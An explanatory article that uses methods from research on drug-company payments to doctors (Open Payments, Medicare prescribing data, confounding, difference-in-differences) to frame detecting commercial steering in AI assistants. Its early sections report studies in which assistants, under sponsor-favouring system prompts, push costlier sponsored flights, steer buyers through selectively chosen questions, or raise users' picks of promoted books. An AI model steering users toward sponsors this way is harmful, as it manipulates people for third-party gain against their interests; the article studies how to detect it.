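# Detecting commercial steering in AI assistants' recommendations with methods from studies of drug company influence on doctors

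## Paid advisers and what it takes to detect influence

Patients rely on doctors to choose their prescription drugs, and more and more shoppers rely in a similar way on AI assistants such as ChatGPT. In both cases, a seller may be paying the adviser or the adviser's owner. Drug companies buy doctors meals and hire them as speakers and consultants, and companies that run assistants sell advertising or take a share of purchases. The person being advised often cannot tell whether the money affected the advice. The US Institute of Medicine calls this a conflict of interest, which it defines as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as financial gain, will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's care. *Deciphering the Sunshine Act* (Saver, 2021) adopts this definition.

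A conflict of interest creates a risk of commercial steering, which is a change in a recommendation caused by someone's payment or commercial interest rather than by the needs of the person advised. Medical researchers learned to look for steering by linking records of companies' payments to doctors with records of what those doctors prescribed. Researchers who look for steering in AI assistants mostly lack such records, but they can run experiments much more easily.

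Patients and people who use AI assistants both find it hard to check the advice they get. *Pharmaceutical marketing* (Alagha and Fugh-Berman, 2022) borrows the phrase "the chooser is not the user" to describe the medical case. The patient pays for the drug and takes it, but the company has to persuade the doctor. Someone who asks an assistant for a product usually still makes the final choice, but with less to go on than before. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a search engine lets people compare several sources before deciding which to trust, while an assistant compresses that comparison into a single answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

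### How drug companies reach doctors

The traditional channel is the sales visit, which the trade calls detailing. A company's representative visits a doctor to promote a drug, leaves free samples, and often provides a meal. About 72,000 representatives worked in the United States in 2012, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Persuading the Prescribers* (2013). Fugh-Berman and Ahari, a former representative, explain in *Following the Script* (2007) that samples help representatives gain access to doctors and get doctors into the habit of prescribing the drug. The habit can override a doctor's own judgment. In a survey of 154 doctors that Alagha and Fugh-Berman review, between 49 and 95 percent of those who gave out samples, depending on the illness described, would give a drug other than the one they preferred.

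Companies also pay some doctors directly to consult or to speak to colleagues about a drug. A speaking fee may influence both the audience and the speaker. The audience hears from a respected peer, and Fugh-Berman and Ahari write that the speaker may show gratitude by prescribing more.

Drug companies spent $20.3 billion on marketing to US health professionals in 2016, according to *Medical Marketing in the United States, 1997-2016* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2019). Most of this, $13.5 billion, went on samples, while $5.6 billion went on sales visits and $979 million on direct payments such as meals and speaking fees. Meals account for roughly 80 percent of direct payments by number, according to *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016).

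The companies usually want doctors to prescribe their drug instead of a substitute. A brand-name drug is the version its developer sells, normally under patent. A generic is a later copy that usually costs much less. According to FDA's *Generic Drug Facts*, the US drug regulator requires a generic to have the same active ingredient, strength and route of administration as the brand-name drug, and to be equivalent in the body. Atorvastatin is the generic form of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Within-class substitutes are less closely matched, because they are different molecules that treat the same condition in a similar way. Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin, for example, both belong to the class called statins. Substitutes help researchers detect influence because comparing them holds the patient's needs nearly constant. If two drugs would serve a patient equally well, the patient's illness cannot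 explain why doctors who had lunch with one manufacturer choose that manufacturer's drug more often.

### What an assistant is made of

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to follow other words. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. The model generally picks each word with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A researcher therefore has to ask the same question many times to learn how often the assistant recommends a given product.

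The company running an AI assistant normally gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation and that the user does not see. The prompt may set the tone of the answers, forbid certain subjects or favour a seller. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested models as flight-booking assistants whose system prompt encouraged them to prioritise airlines that paid the booking company a commission.

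Many assistants also retrieve text from the web. The software runs a search and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model bases its answer partly on them. Retrieval gives an assistant current prices and reviews, but text written by a seller can also end up in the answer, even if the seller has paid nothing to the company that runs the assistant.

### Commercial steering and what resembles it

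Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a definition of commercial influence precise enough to measure. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the situation in which the user asks. The influence of a commercial intervention π is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The left-hand term is the probability that the assistant recommends x with the intervention, and the right-hand term is the probability without it. If an assistant names a hotel chain in 30 of 100 answers without the intervention and in 45 of 100 with it, the influence is 15 percentage points. We subtract the 30 because the chain would have received those recommendations anyway.

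Qiu and Mei apply the definition to three situations: an outside company pays, the company running the assistant favours its own products, or a seller manipulates the assistant without the operator's cooperation. They also allow that influence can help people, for instance by bringing a relevant product to their attention. Commercial steering is narrower because it excludes the part of a change that the advised person's needs would justify.

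That exclusion covers useful information from sellers. A representative may tell a doctor about a new drug that is better for some patients, and the doctor's prescribing should then change. In a survey that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, about three quarters of 2,608 doctors found representatives' information very or somewhat useful, though only 9 percent called it very accurate. Fugh-Berman and Ahari counter that a real educational service would reach every doctor, whereas representatives ignore those who prescribe little. This is a good argument about motive, but it doesn't settle whether a given change in prescribing was good for patients. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem better in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*. They studied drugs in situations where guidelines advise against them or where a cheaper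 equivalent exists, so better information can't easily explain extra prescribing.

A preference for well-known brands can also look like steering. Language models learn from text that mentions famous brands often, and *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models favored established brands in their recommendations even when no one had paid for it. Finding that an assistant recommends a big advertiser more often than a small rival is therefore little evidence of steering. Wu and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so that sponsorship didn't depend on how well known an airline was.

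An assistant can also choose the wrong product by mistake. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, had AI agents, models that operate a web browser on a user's behalf, buy products in simulated online shops. Each task had exactly one best product. With every promotional device in the shop switched off, the agents still bought a different product in 21.4 percent of runs. In another test, a request named two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop. In 86 of 100 runs, the agent bought the product that best met the first preference among those it had inspected. Nobody profits from the order in which a user lists preferences, but a single such purchase would look the same as commercial steering towards the manufacturer.

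### One reasonable choice, ten thousand times

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs* reports that, in a study by DeJong and colleagues, doctors who had received a single meal promoting rosuvastatin had 1.18 times the odds of prescribing it over other statins. As an illustration, if doctors who had eaten no such meal would choose rosuvastatin for 2,000 of 10,000 patients for whom any statin would do, their odds of choosing it would be 0.25. If the meal caused the whole difference, it would raise those odds to 0.295, which corresponds to about 2,280 patients.

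Every one of those 2,280 prescriptions is defensible, but about 280 of them would not have been written without the meal, and nothing in a patient's file shows which. A small sample is also unlikely to reveal the pattern. A researcher would need roughly 3,400 prescriptions from each group of doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. In practice the researcher would need more, because prescriptions by the same doctor resemble one another.

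Answers from assistants can be just as hard to fault one at a time. When Wu and colleagues had users ask for a flight on one airline, the models often brought up a more expensive sponsored flight on another, but the researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the assistant steers the user through its choice of questions and the final recommendation follows honestly from the answers. An assistant might ask a laptop buyer about battery life, where the favoured laptop excels, and never ask about weight, which the buyer cares about more. In the paper's simulated tests, a mild commercial instruction had no effect, but the problem appeared when the researchers deliberately directed the choice of questions.

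### The three things a detector needs

Since single recommendations reveal so little, detection depends on comparing many of them, and the comparison needs three ingredients.

One requirement for detecting influence is an exposure record, which shows who paid whom, when, how much and for which product. For US doctors, the main source is Open Payments, a federal database of payments that companies must report. Drug samples are exempt from reporting, according to Kaiser Permanente's *‘Free’ drug samples aren’t really free* (2025), but they made up two thirds of the 2016 marketing total. Direct payments made up under 5 percent. Sales visits, samples and meals tend to come together, so an effect that researchers attribute to a $20 lunch in the database may be partly due to the sales talk and samples that came with it.

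Detecting influence also takes an outcome record, which shows what the adviser then recommended or prescribed. Pharmacies and insurers create such records when they process prescriptions. Drug companies were using these records before outside researchers could match them to a national record of payments. Fugh-Berman and Ahari describe data firms that bought records from pharmacies and sold them to manufacturers, who used them to see whether promotion was working. One firm's records covered about 70 percent of prescriptions filled in community pharmacies. For assistants, advertising and commission contracts are comparable to the payment records, and conversation logs to the prescription records. The company that runs the assistant holds both, and Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs.

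Finally, detecting influence requires an estimate of what the adviser would have recommended without the payment, called the counterfactual. The same consultation with a doctor doesn't happen twice, so researchers have to approximate the counterfactual from other doctors or from the same doctor at another time. They can come much closer with an AI assistant. Li and colleagues ran every task in two versions of a shop, one with promotional devices and one without, keeping the request, products and prices the same. The AI agents bought the best product in 78.6 percent of runs without the devices and in 17.3 percent with them. Salvi and colleagues set their counterfactual by randomly marking a fifth of the books in an online catalogue as sponsored. People choosing without regard to sponsorship would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. When the researchers told the assistant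 to promote those books, 61.2 percent of participants picked one.

### Why a correlation is not enough

A researcher who has records of exposure and outcomes but no good counterfactual can show only a correlation. In medicine, that correlation is well established. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 19 studies, 15 of which consistently linked contact with industry to more inappropriate prescribing, lower prescribing quality or higher costs. Influence is one of several possible explanations for that result.

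Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both payment and prescribing. A cardiologist who sees hundreds of patients with high cholesterol will write many statin prescriptions and also meet many statin representatives, and the two numbers would rise together even if the representatives persuaded nobody. Targeting, the sponsors' deliberate choice of whom to pay, makes this worse. According to Fugh-Berman and Ahari, companies ranked doctors from one to ten by the number of prescriptions they wrote and lavished attention on those at the top. Even when larger payments go with more prescribing, which looks like a dose effect, the reason may only be that companies spend more on busier doctors. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a 2026 review of research on painkillers, gives this warning about the eight studies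 in which it found such a pattern.

In reverse causation, prescribing leads to payment. For example, a company looking for speakers tends to invite doctors who already use its drug. Dates help, since a payment in March cannot have resulted from a prescription in June, but they aren't enough because companies also try to predict which doctors are about to change their prescribing. The trade literature that Fugh-Berman and Ahari quote has a category of "growers", early adopters of a brand whose enthusiasm the company wants to sustain. If a grower's prescriptions rise after a company dinner, they might have risen without it.

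Mitchell and colleagues studied the use of denosumab, a drug that protects bone, in men with a form of prostate cancer for which guidelines do not recommend it. Among patients whose oncologist had received a payment connected with the drug in the preceding year, 49.5 percent got it, compared with 31.4 percent of the others. After adjusting for the patients' characteristics and the calendar year, the researchers found a gap of 17.5 percentage points. When they compared each oncologist's prescribing in periods with and without payments, the gap fell to 7.4 points. More than half of the original difference apparently came from differences between doctors who accept payments and those who don't. The remaining 7.4 points are better evidence of influence, but a doctor who was becoming more interested in denosumab might both attend the manufacturer's dinners and prescribe more of the drug.

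Ads in AI assistants are also targeted. Advertisers want to appear where people are already asking about their kind of product, and Qiu and Mei report that OpenAI, for example, selects ads in ChatGPT mainly by their relevance to the conversation. An advertised brand will therefore tend to turn up in answers near its own ads even if the ads don't influence the answers. Brand size is also a confounder, because large brands advertise more and are more familiar to the model. An experimenter can remove both problems by assigning sponsorship at random, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines, but they used an experimental sponsor and system prompt. On a live service, companies choose whether to advertise, so researchers face the same problems as those who study drug companies' influence on doctors.

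## Payment records joined to prescribing records

Research on drug companies' influence became much easier after August 2013, when the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the Affordable Care Act, began to require companies to report what they gave doctors. The act also created the Open Payments database, which the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs. CMS also runs Medicare, which insures Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, and it publishes figures on what each doctor prescribes to Medicare patients. Researchers can join these figures to the payment records.

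### What companies have to report

Manufacturers of drugs and medical devices, and some distributors and purchasing organisations, must report their payments to physicians and teaching hospitals. Since 2021, they must also report payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some similar professionals. CMS's *Data Publication Overview* (2026) divides the payments into three types. General payments include meals, gifts, travel and speaking fees. Research payments fall under a formal research agreement. Ownership interests are stakes that doctors or their close relatives hold in the company.

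Companies can leave some small payments out of the register. In 2025 a company did not have to report anything worth less than $13.46, according to CMS's *Data Collection*, unless its payments to the same person came to more than $134.54 over the year. It could therefore buy a doctor ten $13 lunches without reporting them. Free samples and educational materials for patients are exempt at any value, and a sales visit without food gives the company nothing to report. Companies can also delay publication of research payments connected with new products for up to four years.

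CMS's *Open Payments Public Use Files* (2026) describes the 91 columns in each general payment record. They identify the doctor by name, address, specialty and National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number unique to each US health care provider. They also give the company, the amount, the date, the nature of the payment (such as a meal or consulting fee) and up to five products connected with it. The dates and amounts can be inexact. A company may combine several payments in one record under the date of the first, and if a dinner covered three drugs, the record gives a single amount for all of them.

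Doctors can check the records before the public sees them. For payments made in 2025, companies submitted their data in February and March 2026. Doctors then had 45 days, from April 1 to May 15, to dispute anything they thought wrong, and companies had 15 more days to make corrections. CMS published the data on June 30 and will refresh them in January 2027. Checking is voluntary, so errors can go unnoticed. If a doctor and a company can't settle a dispute in time, CMS publishes the record and marks it as disputed.

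The 2025 records total $14.67 billion in 17.07 million entries, according to CMS's *Data Overview*. That year, 1,833 companies paid 667,898 physicians, 362,261 other practitioners and 1,327 teaching hospitals. Research payments were $9.50 billion, general payments $3.92 billion and ownership interests $1.25 billion. General payments were about 18 percent higher than the $3.33 billion that CMS (2025) reported for 2024. They make up 27 percent of the money but 95 percent of the entries, and most research on prescribing concentrates on them. *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators* notes that research payments have been studied much less, although they are the largest category by value.

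### What Medicare records about prescriptions

Part D is Medicare's coverage for prescription drugs. When a pharmacy fills a prescription under Part D, the patient's insurer sends Medicare a record of it, and CMS adds up these records for each prescriber and drug. Each row in the file gives the prescriber's NPI, the drug's brand and generic names, the number of prescriptions filled (including refills), the days' supply and the total cost. CMS's *Medicare Part D Prescribers* (2026) describes the latest file, which covers 2013 to 2024, so the 2025 payments can't yet be matched to prescriptions from the same year.

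To protect patients' privacy, CMS leaves out any drug for which a prescriber had fewer than 11 prescriptions in the year, which removes most prescribers of rarely used drugs. *Industry Payments to Physician Specialists Who Prescribe Repository Corticotropin* (Hartung, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) examined a hormone injection that cost $38,892 a vial and had little evidence behind most of its uses. In 2015, 1,743 prescribers ordered it for Medicare patients, but only 300 met the threshold. Those 300 accounted for more than half of Medicare's spending on the drug. The study could examine these frequent prescribers in detail, but it couldn't show what distinguished them from the 1,443 who prescribed the drug occasionally.

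CMS's *Medicare Part D Prescribers Datasets* (2026) lists other limitations of the file. The file omits patients with other insurance, so it may not represent a doctor's whole practice. Pharmacies sometimes enter the wrong prescriber, and some prescriptions appear under a clinic's number instead of the doctor's. The costs exclude rebates that manufacturers pay after the sale, so they can overstate the net cost of a brand-name drug.

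### Local laws and Dollars for Docs

Before the federal register existed, researchers relied on a few local laws and on journalists. A 2004 law in Washington, DC, required drug companies to report their advertising, their sales representatives' salaries, and gifts worth more than $25. Wood, Podrasky and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia*, combined these local records with the first months of Open Payments to cover all of 2013. Prescribers who had received gifts averaged $135 per prescription, compared with $85 for the rest, and brand-name drugs made up 33.5 percent of their prescriptions instead of 25.7 percent. These averages don't adjust for specialty. Within specialties, the researchers found higher costs among gift recipients in six and no significant difference in eleven others. Some of those groups were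 small, but part of the overall gap may reflect which specialties receive gifts.

From 2010, the news organisation ProPublica collected payment records that some companies had disclosed on their own websites and put them in a searchable database called Dollars for Docs. Once the federal records were available, ProPublica joined them to Part D data. Mukherjee (2016) reports that doctors who received more industry money prescribed a higher share of brand-name drugs. ProPublica cautioned that it had counted all brand-name drugs together, so the analysis didn't directly link payments to the paying companies' own products.

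### How to join the records

Researchers first have to find the same doctor in both files. This was hard in the early years because the law barred CMS from releasing the NPI with the payments. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, first matched doctors on full name, middle initial and ZIP code, then accepted matches without the initial or without the ZIP code. They matched 341,644 of 407,220 paid doctors, and nearly all the others were clinicians with no Medicare prescriptions on file. The payment files now include the NPI, though CMS's April 2026 guide to the prescriber files is out of date on this point. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* uses the NPI to match doctors directly. Researchers normally count a doctor with no payment record as unpaid, so a failed match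 puts a paid doctor in the unpaid group, which tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Next, the researcher assigns each payment to a drug. Hartung and colleagues counted only the payments that the manufacturer had marked as relating to corticotropin, and recorded its other payments separately. When a dinner covered several drugs, the records don't show which was discussed most, so the researcher must choose whether to count the dinner once for each drug or divide its value among them.

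The researcher also has to choose the drugs that the doctor might have prescribed instead. If the set is too broad, differences between patients will look like differences between doctors. The oncology study defined a set of competing drugs for each comparison and kept only doctors who had prescribed from that set in three consecutive years, which excluded doctors who had no occasion to choose. Hartung and colleagues used comparison drugs to check their result. They tested whether corticotropin payments were associated with spending on cheap synthetic steroids such as prednisone. The manufacturer of corticotropin gains nothing from a prednisone prescription, so if payments predicted both, the likely reason would be that the paid doctors had sicker patients.

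For each doctor, the researcher then calculates the sponsored drug's share of its class:

share = prescriptions for the sponsored drug ÷ prescriptions for all drugs in the class

A share is more informative than a count because a busy doctor prescribes more of everything.

Finally, the researcher adjusts for other differences between paid and unpaid doctors, usually with a regression. One common form is

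log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βM + γZ

Here p is the probability that a prescription in the class is for the sponsored drug. M is 1 if the doctor had a meal and 0 otherwise, and Z stands for characteristics such as specialty and practice size. The odds ratio for the meal among doctors with the same Z is e^β. The adjustment works only for recorded characteristics.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose drug B is a brand-name drug and C and D are generics in the same class. The payment file shows that Dr. Lee, a cardiologist, received an $18 lunch connected with drug B. The prescriber file shows 42 prescriptions for B, 158 for C and 100 for D, so B's share is 42 ÷ 300, or 14 percent.

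The researcher repeats this for 200 doctors, each of whom wrote 300 prescriptions in the class:

| Invented data | Paid doctors | Drug B's share | Unpaid doctors | Drug B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 80 | 14% | 20 | 12% |
| Family doctors | 20 | 6% | 80 | 4% |
| All doctors | 100 | 12.4% | 100 | 5.6% |

Across all doctors, the rate of prescribing drug B is 6.8 percentage points higher among those who received payments than among those who didn't. Within each specialty, the difference is only 2 points. The rest arises because cardiologists prescribe more of drug B and also get more lunches from drug companies. Even the 2-point difference could arise because companies target doctors within each specialty who already prescribe more of the drug.

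The same 2-point difference corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2 among cardiologists and 1.5 among family doctors. Odds ratios tend to make a difference look larger for drugs that doctors rarely use.

Missing rows can distort the example further. Unpaid family doctors average 12 prescriptions for drug B, so many of them would write fewer than 11 and be left out of the file. Fewer paid family doctors would be left out, because they average 18. If the researcher treats missing rows as zeros, a doctor who wrote ten prescriptions is counted as having written none. This would lower the unpaid average more than the paid average and make the gap look wider than it is.

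### What the early studies found

Perlis and Perlis did one of the first national joins, covering 725,169 doctors in the 2013 prescribing data. About 47 percent had received a payment in the second half of the year. Those doctors received $1,750 on average, but the median was only $138 because a few received very large sums. Within each of 12 specialties, the researchers divided the paid doctors into five equal groups by amount and compared each group with unpaid colleagues. After they adjusted for sex, region, practice size and other factors, the best-paid fifth's prescriptions cost more per patient in every specialty. The difference ranged from $27 in general surgery to $2,931 in neurology.

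These figures are weak evidence of steering, because Perlis and Perlis measured a doctor's total drug costs and not the use of the paying company's drugs. Neurologists who specialise in multiple sclerosis have to prescribe expensive drugs, and they are also the doctors that the makers of those drugs most want to meet. Perlis and Perlis suggest that such specialisation may explain the large gap in neurology. In most specialties, costs still rose with payments after they adjusted for the share of brand-name prescriptions. This could be because payments influenced prescribing, but it would fit equally well if paid doctors treated conditions that need costlier drugs.

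DeJong and colleagues addressed the question more directly by linking meals to particular drugs. They chose the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes and identified the doctors who had received a meal promoting it. Their sample was 279,669 doctors, each of whom had written more than 20 prescriptions in at least one of the classes, according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe Certain* (2016). The researchers adjusted for specialty, region, practice size, years since graduation, the number of prescriptions in the class and several other characteristics, including each doctor's overall use of brand-name drugs. A general preference for brands is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

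| Drug promoted at the meal | Alternatives | Average share of class | Odds ratio for one meal | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor) | Other statins | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic) | Other drugs of the same type for high blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (Benicar) | Two related classes of blood pressure drugs | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) | Other antidepressants in two classes | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

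The last column applies each odds ratio to the drug's average share, treating that as the share among doctors who had no meal. Desvenlafaxine has the highest odds ratio but the smallest gain, about seven extra prescriptions per thousand. Rosuvastatin's gain is twice as large, although its odds ratio is the lowest. The huge sample makes the margins of error tiny (1.17 to 1.18 for rosuvastatin), but it reduces only random error, not bias from confounding or targeting.

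Sharma, Vadhariya and colleagues (2018), in *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, chose six costly products that are hard to justify on medical grounds because cheaper alternatives are similarly effective. One was Vimovo, which combines the painkiller naproxen with a drug that protects the stomach. Sixty tablets had a list price of $2,259, while the two ingredients cost about $231 separately. The researchers paired each product with a brand-name alternative and a generic one, and checked which of 667,278 doctors had prescribed each drug in 2014. Because the public file omits small counts, doctors effectively counted as prescribing a drug only if they had prescribed it at least 11 times.

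Doctors who had received a payment from any drug company had 1.45 times the odds of prescribing Vimovo. For those paid by Vimovo's own manufacturer, the odds ratio was 5.96. For a combined blood pressure drug, amlodipine with olmesartan, the corresponding odds ratios were 1.42 and 2.40. Steering would produce this stronger link to the manufacturer's own payments, but a company that sells a niche product will also court the few doctors who already use it. Only 787 doctors prescribed Vimovo. Two of the six products had fewer than 90 prescribers each, and the researchers found no significant association for either.

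Paid doctors were also less likely to prescribe most of the generics, but some of this pattern comes from the study design. Each comparison included only doctors who had prescribed at least one of the three drugs, so anyone who had prescribed neither brand must have prescribed the generic. Sharma and colleagues also report that the associations became much smaller after adjusting for specialty and for prescribing volume in the drug's category. Their raw figures, like those in the invented example, partly reflected differences in which patients the doctors treat.

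### The 2021 review and newer studies

Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* Payments were associated with more prescribing of the kind studied in 89 of the 101 analyses, and no study found only null results. The reviewers concluded that the evidence suggests payments cause the increase, because 25 studies found that prescribing rose with the size of payments and nine found that it rose after payments were made. They also judged 21 of the 36 studies to have a serious risk of bias and warned that journals may have published positive results more readily.

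This consistency makes it very unlikely that the association is due to chance. It does less to rule out targeting, which would push the results of nearly all these studies in the same direction. The studies are also not fully independent. For example, the study by Perlis and Perlis and the one by DeJong and colleagues used payments from almost the same months and prescriptions from the same year.

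A more recent study, *Industry payments to US neurologists related to multiple sclerosis drugs and prescribing* (Sayed, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors for longer and looked at competing companies, using payments and prescriptions from 2015 to 2019. HealthDay's *Industry payments common among neurologists prescribing MS drugs* reports that 78.5 percent of the 7,401 neurologists received payments, totaling $163.6 million. The median was $779, but the top tenth of recipients received just over 95 percent of the money. Neurologists were more likely to prescribe a company's drugs if it had paid them, especially if the payments were large, recent and sustained over several years.

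In the same study, neurologists whom only a competitor had paid were less likely to prescribe a company's drugs, HMP Global Learning Network reports. If doctors who take payments simply liked new, expensive drugs, those paid by one company should have prescribed more of its rivals' drugs too. The finding therefore rules out a general enthusiasm for brands as the main explanation, but a company may still have paid doctors because they already preferred its product.

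Two studies from 2026 linked payments to fewer generic prescriptions. One, a Yale study published in *Pulmonary Circulation*, looked at doctors who treat high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. PH-KSP's *Do financial conflicts of interest influence medical prescribing practices?* (2026) reports that doctors in that study who received payments related to a particular drug prescribed it more often and used fewer generics. The other, *Industry Payments and Prescribing of Brand-Name Multiple Sclerosis Medications in Medicare* (2026), also linked payments to higher costs for patients.

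### Larger payments and surprisingly small ones

In a dose-response relationship, the outcome rises with the amount of exposure. DejJong and colleagues found one for meals, since doctors who had several meals, or meals costing more than $20, prescribed the promoted drugs at higher rates. Hartung and colleagues studied specialists who often prescribed corticotropin. Those who received more than $10,000 from its manufacturer accounted for an average of $1.30 million in Medicare spending on the drug, compared with about $595,000 for those who received $25 or less.

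Doctors who refuse all payments may be more cautious about new drugs or more sceptical of industry than doctors who accept them. These attitudes could create a gap in prescribing between the two groups, but they can't explain why prescribing rises with payment among doctors who all accept money. That rise could still be explained by companies targeting heavy prescribers.

The results for single meals attracted attention because the sums were so small. Earlier studies had found associations between prescribing and large payments such as speaking fees and royalties, but this study was the first to find an association for a single meal, according to UCSF's *With a Free Meal from Pharma, Doctors Are More Likely to Prescribe* (2016). Many rules had treated modest gifts as harmless. Wood and colleagues note that Minnesota allowed gifts and food worth up to $50 a year, and that the industry's voluntary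 code permitted educational gifts of up to $100. It also seems unlikely that a well-paid doctor would change a treatment decision for a $20 lunch.

Wood and colleagues explain the effect by reciprocity, the sense that one owes something in return for a gift, which even a small gift can create without the doctor noticing. Adams Dudley, the senior researcher on the DeJong study, stressed instead that a meal gives the representative a chance to talk about the product. Open Payments data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the food matters, a ban on meals would reduce steering, but if the conversation matters, representatives could continue it without lunch.

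A third possibility is that the lunch is mainly a sign of something else, such as existing demand for the drug. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments to physicians associated with higher prescribing of 2 drug classes* (2016) describes a comparison of 306 US hospital regions. One additional payment, with a median value of $13, was associated with 94 more days of prescriptions for oral blood thinners in the region, or about three months' treatment for one patient. That increase is large for a $13 payment, which is a reason to suspect that companies also bought more lunches where demand was already high. And because the comparison was between regions, the doctors who ate the lunches may not be the ones who wrote the extra prescriptions.

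### What joined records leave open

The public files contain only totals for each doctor, so they don't show why a doctor prescribed nebivolol, whether an older drug had already failed or whether the patient did well. Mitchell and colleagues note in their 2023 cancer study that earlier research had mostly found doctors switching between equivalent drugs, and had not tested whether payments improved or worsened patients' care. None of the 19 studies in *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* measured patients' health. A higher share of prescriptions for a costly brand is evidence of higher spending but doesn't establish that the treatment was wrong.

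The unpaid doctors are also an imperfect comparison group. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties*, 67 percent of US physicians received a payment between 2015 and 2017. The other 33 percent may differ from them in ways that aren't in either set of records, such as working in a hospital that bans sales visits. Some unpaid doctors will still have met sales representatives and accepted samples. If that contact influenced them, comparing them with paid doctors would understate the influence of marketing as a whole.

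The most serious gap in the early studies is that they don't establish whether the payments came before the prescribing. DeJong and colleagues had payment records only for August to December 2013 but prescriptions for the whole year, so many of the prescriptions they counted came before any meal in their records. A doctor who had favoured Crestor since January and went to a Crestor lunch in October would look the same as a doctor who began to favour it because of the lunch. To tell them apart, researchers need to see what each doctor prescribed before and after the first payment.

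## Separating influence from targeting in prescribing studies

Drug companies choose which doctors to pay, and those choices alone could produce the associations in the joined records. Even if no payment had ever changed what a doctor prescribed, paid doctors would prescribe more of the drug than unpaid ones, prescribing would rise with the size of the payments, and the link would be strongest for the paying company's own products.

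Drug companies also know enough about doctors to target them well. *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) reports that sales forces keep databases on each doctor's practice, prescribing and past contacts with the firm. The value of a visit depends on how many suitable patients the doctor has, which drugs the doctor already prefers and how strongly the doctor is likely to respond. These records can lead a company to pay doctors whose prescribing is about to rise anyway.

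Companies probably wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on marketing that had no effect at all, but their spending doesn't show how large the effect is. They can also mistake their own good targeting for persuasion if they judge their sales force by comparing visited doctors with unvisited ones. Researchers have therefore looked for comparisons in which targeting can't explain the difference, or can explain only part of it.

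### Comparing changes instead of levels

In a difference-in-differences comparison, the researcher takes the change in prescribing among doctors who began to receive payments and subtracts the change over the same period among doctors who didn't:

effect = (paid after − paid before) − (unpaid after − unpaid before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug B's share of its class rose from 30 to 34 percent among paid doctors after their first payment, while it rose from 20 to 22 percent among unpaid doctors. A researcher with only the later figures would see a gap of 12 percentage points, 10 of which existed before the first payment. Because the drug also gained 2 points among doctors who received nothing, the estimated effect of payment is (34 − 30) − (22 − 20), or 2 points.

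The subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups, such as specialty or a lasting taste for new drugs. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the payments, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. The result also depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or in proportion to the starting value. The unpaid doctors' share grew by a tenth of its starting value. If the paid doctors' share would also have grown by a tenth without the payments, it would have reached 33 percent, and the effect would be 1 percentage point instead of 2.

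Nobody can observe what paid doctors would have prescribed without the payments, but researchers can check whether paid and unpaid doctors' prescribing followed parallel trends before the payments began (a pre-trend check). The table below gives two invented histories that end with the same figures.

| Drug B's share of its class | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after first payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
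| Unpaid doctors | 16% | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Paid doctors, parallel history | 26% | 28% | 30% | 34% |
| Paid doctors, rising history | 22% | 26% | 30% | 34% |

With the parallel history, the gap stays at 10 points for three years and widens only after the payment, so the estimate of 2 points is believable. With the rising history, the gap is already widening by 2 points a year before the payment, so the payment apparently changes nothing. A researcher with data for only years 3 and 4 couldn't tell the two cases apart.

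Even if prescribing shows no trend before a payment, the payment may not have caused a later increase. Suppose a doctor reads about a drug in March and, because of that, starts prescribing it in April, the same month they accept the manufacturer's dinner invitation. The earlier data will still look flat. In a small sample, random variation can also hide a real trend.

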